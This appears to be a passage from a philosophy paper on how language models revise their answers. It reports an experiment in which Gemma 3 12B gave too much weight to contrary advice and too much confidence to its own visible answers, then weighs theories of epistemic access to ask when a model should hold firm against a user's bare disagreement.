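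The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt gave it advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and chose whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer. The second prompt also either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, a model can't remember its first answer unless the prompt includes it. The researchers measured confidence by token probability, adjusted to improve its calibration.

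For comparison, they calculated how an ideal observer would update. If the initial confidence is $p$ and the adviser's accuracy is $a$, the confidence after contrary advice should be

$$p'=\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, so the formula leaves $p$ unchanged. The next table shows how far, on average, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal figure.

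| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma overconfident even when it received no advice. The researchers checked that Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer it saw, using an easy task about which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed Gemma its own answer.

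Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence, while contrary advice lowered it too much. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved about 2.6 times as much as it should have after disagreement, but only about 1.1 times as much after agreement. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its mind in 85.0% of cases with its first answer hidden and in 39.2% with it visible. After an adjustment for the boost from seeing its answer, Gemma still gave contrary advice about twice its proper weight. The two biases partly cancel when the answer is visible, so Gemma's average confidence can be nearly right even though it weighs the evidence badly.

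Gemma changed its answer less often when its initial confidence was higher. When its answer was hidden, the rate of switching fell quite abruptly as confidence rose. If an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched when its initial confidence was below 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and to 0.96 for one with 70%. Random sampling would have caused some of this switching anyway, but Gemma was clearly responding to advice that should have had no effect.

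The researchers didn't change Gemma's confidence directly, so the thresholds show that confidence predicts changes of mind, not that it causes them. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see, while a small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all. The experiment differs from an ordinary argument with a user because users rarely state how accurate they are.

### A disagreement without new evidence

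Suppose a model has chosen one of two options, and the user says the choice is wrong but gives no reason. In one version, a probe gives the model's answer a 0.9 chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.6. In the other, the probe gives 0.4 and the model states 0.95. One possible norm is that a model should hold firm only as far as its accessible justification supports its answer.

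The rejection itself provides a little evidence if the user is right more often than not. The formula above applies here too, with $a$ as the user's accuracy:

| Confidence before the rejection | After it, if the user is right 50% of the time | After it, if the user is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

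What the model should do therefore depends mostly on which figure represents its accessible justification. The readings of access give different recommendations:

| Reading of access | Probe 0.9, model says 0.6 | Probe 0.4, model says 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual awareness | Keep the answer tentatively | Hold firm only if the model is aware of good grounds |
| Ready access or potential awareness | Hold firm if a recheck would bring out the signal | Switch if a recheck would bring out the signal |
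| Privileged access | Keep the answer tentatively, because the signal doesn't count | Hold firm only on other privileged grounds |
| Mentalism, if the signal is evidence | Hold firm, unless other evidence outweighs it | Switch, unless other evidence outweighs it |
| Causal internalism | Hold firm if the signal can act as a reason | Switch if the signal can act as a reason |

If access requires actual awareness, a model's stated confidence is not enough, because confidence isn't a ground for a belief. Norman could be 95% sure that the President is in New York and still have no justification. On this view, a model that reports 0.95 confidence should keep its answer only if it is also aware of something that supports the answer, such as a relevant fact in its reasoning.

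If access means ready access, the recommendation depends on what would happen if the model checked its answer. In the second version, a doubt the model could easily discover would be like the note on Gibbons's refrigerator. The model should have noticed it, even if it didn't. The check would have to leave out the user's opinion, because the model might otherwise change its answer to match it. If no ordinary question would bring out the signal, an accessibilist has to ignore the probe's figure and apply the norm to whatever else the model can access.

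If an outsider can read the signal more reliably and with less computation than the model can report it, as Song and colleagues' condition suggests, then a requirement of privileged access excludes the signal in both versions. Mentalists don't have to accept the probe's figure either. The state that leads the model to say 0.6 or 0.95 may also be mental, and Feldman and Conee would consider what all the model's evidence supports together. For McAllister, it matters whether the signal can change the model's belief as a reason would, and it wouldn't be enough for the signal to influence the wording of the reply.

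If models respond to stated confidence roughly as Gemma responded to its token probabilities with its answer hidden, they will tend to do the opposite of what the probe suggests. A model with a stated confidence of 0.6 would usually give in, even to a user who was right only half the time, and one at 0.95 would usually hold firm. Seeing its first answer would make a model more likely to hold firm at either level. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should perhaps remain stable during a conversation, but they leave open whether a state must be stable to count as a belief. Stability would help in the first version of this case and do harm in the second.

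Someone running the model could put the probe's figure into the conversation, along with the probe's accuracy record. The model would then be like the woman with blindsight after researchers tell her how often her guesses are right. It could cite the figure to the user and use it as a reason to keep or change its answer. The model would have ready access to the figure, but not privileged access, because anyone reading the conversation could use it too.
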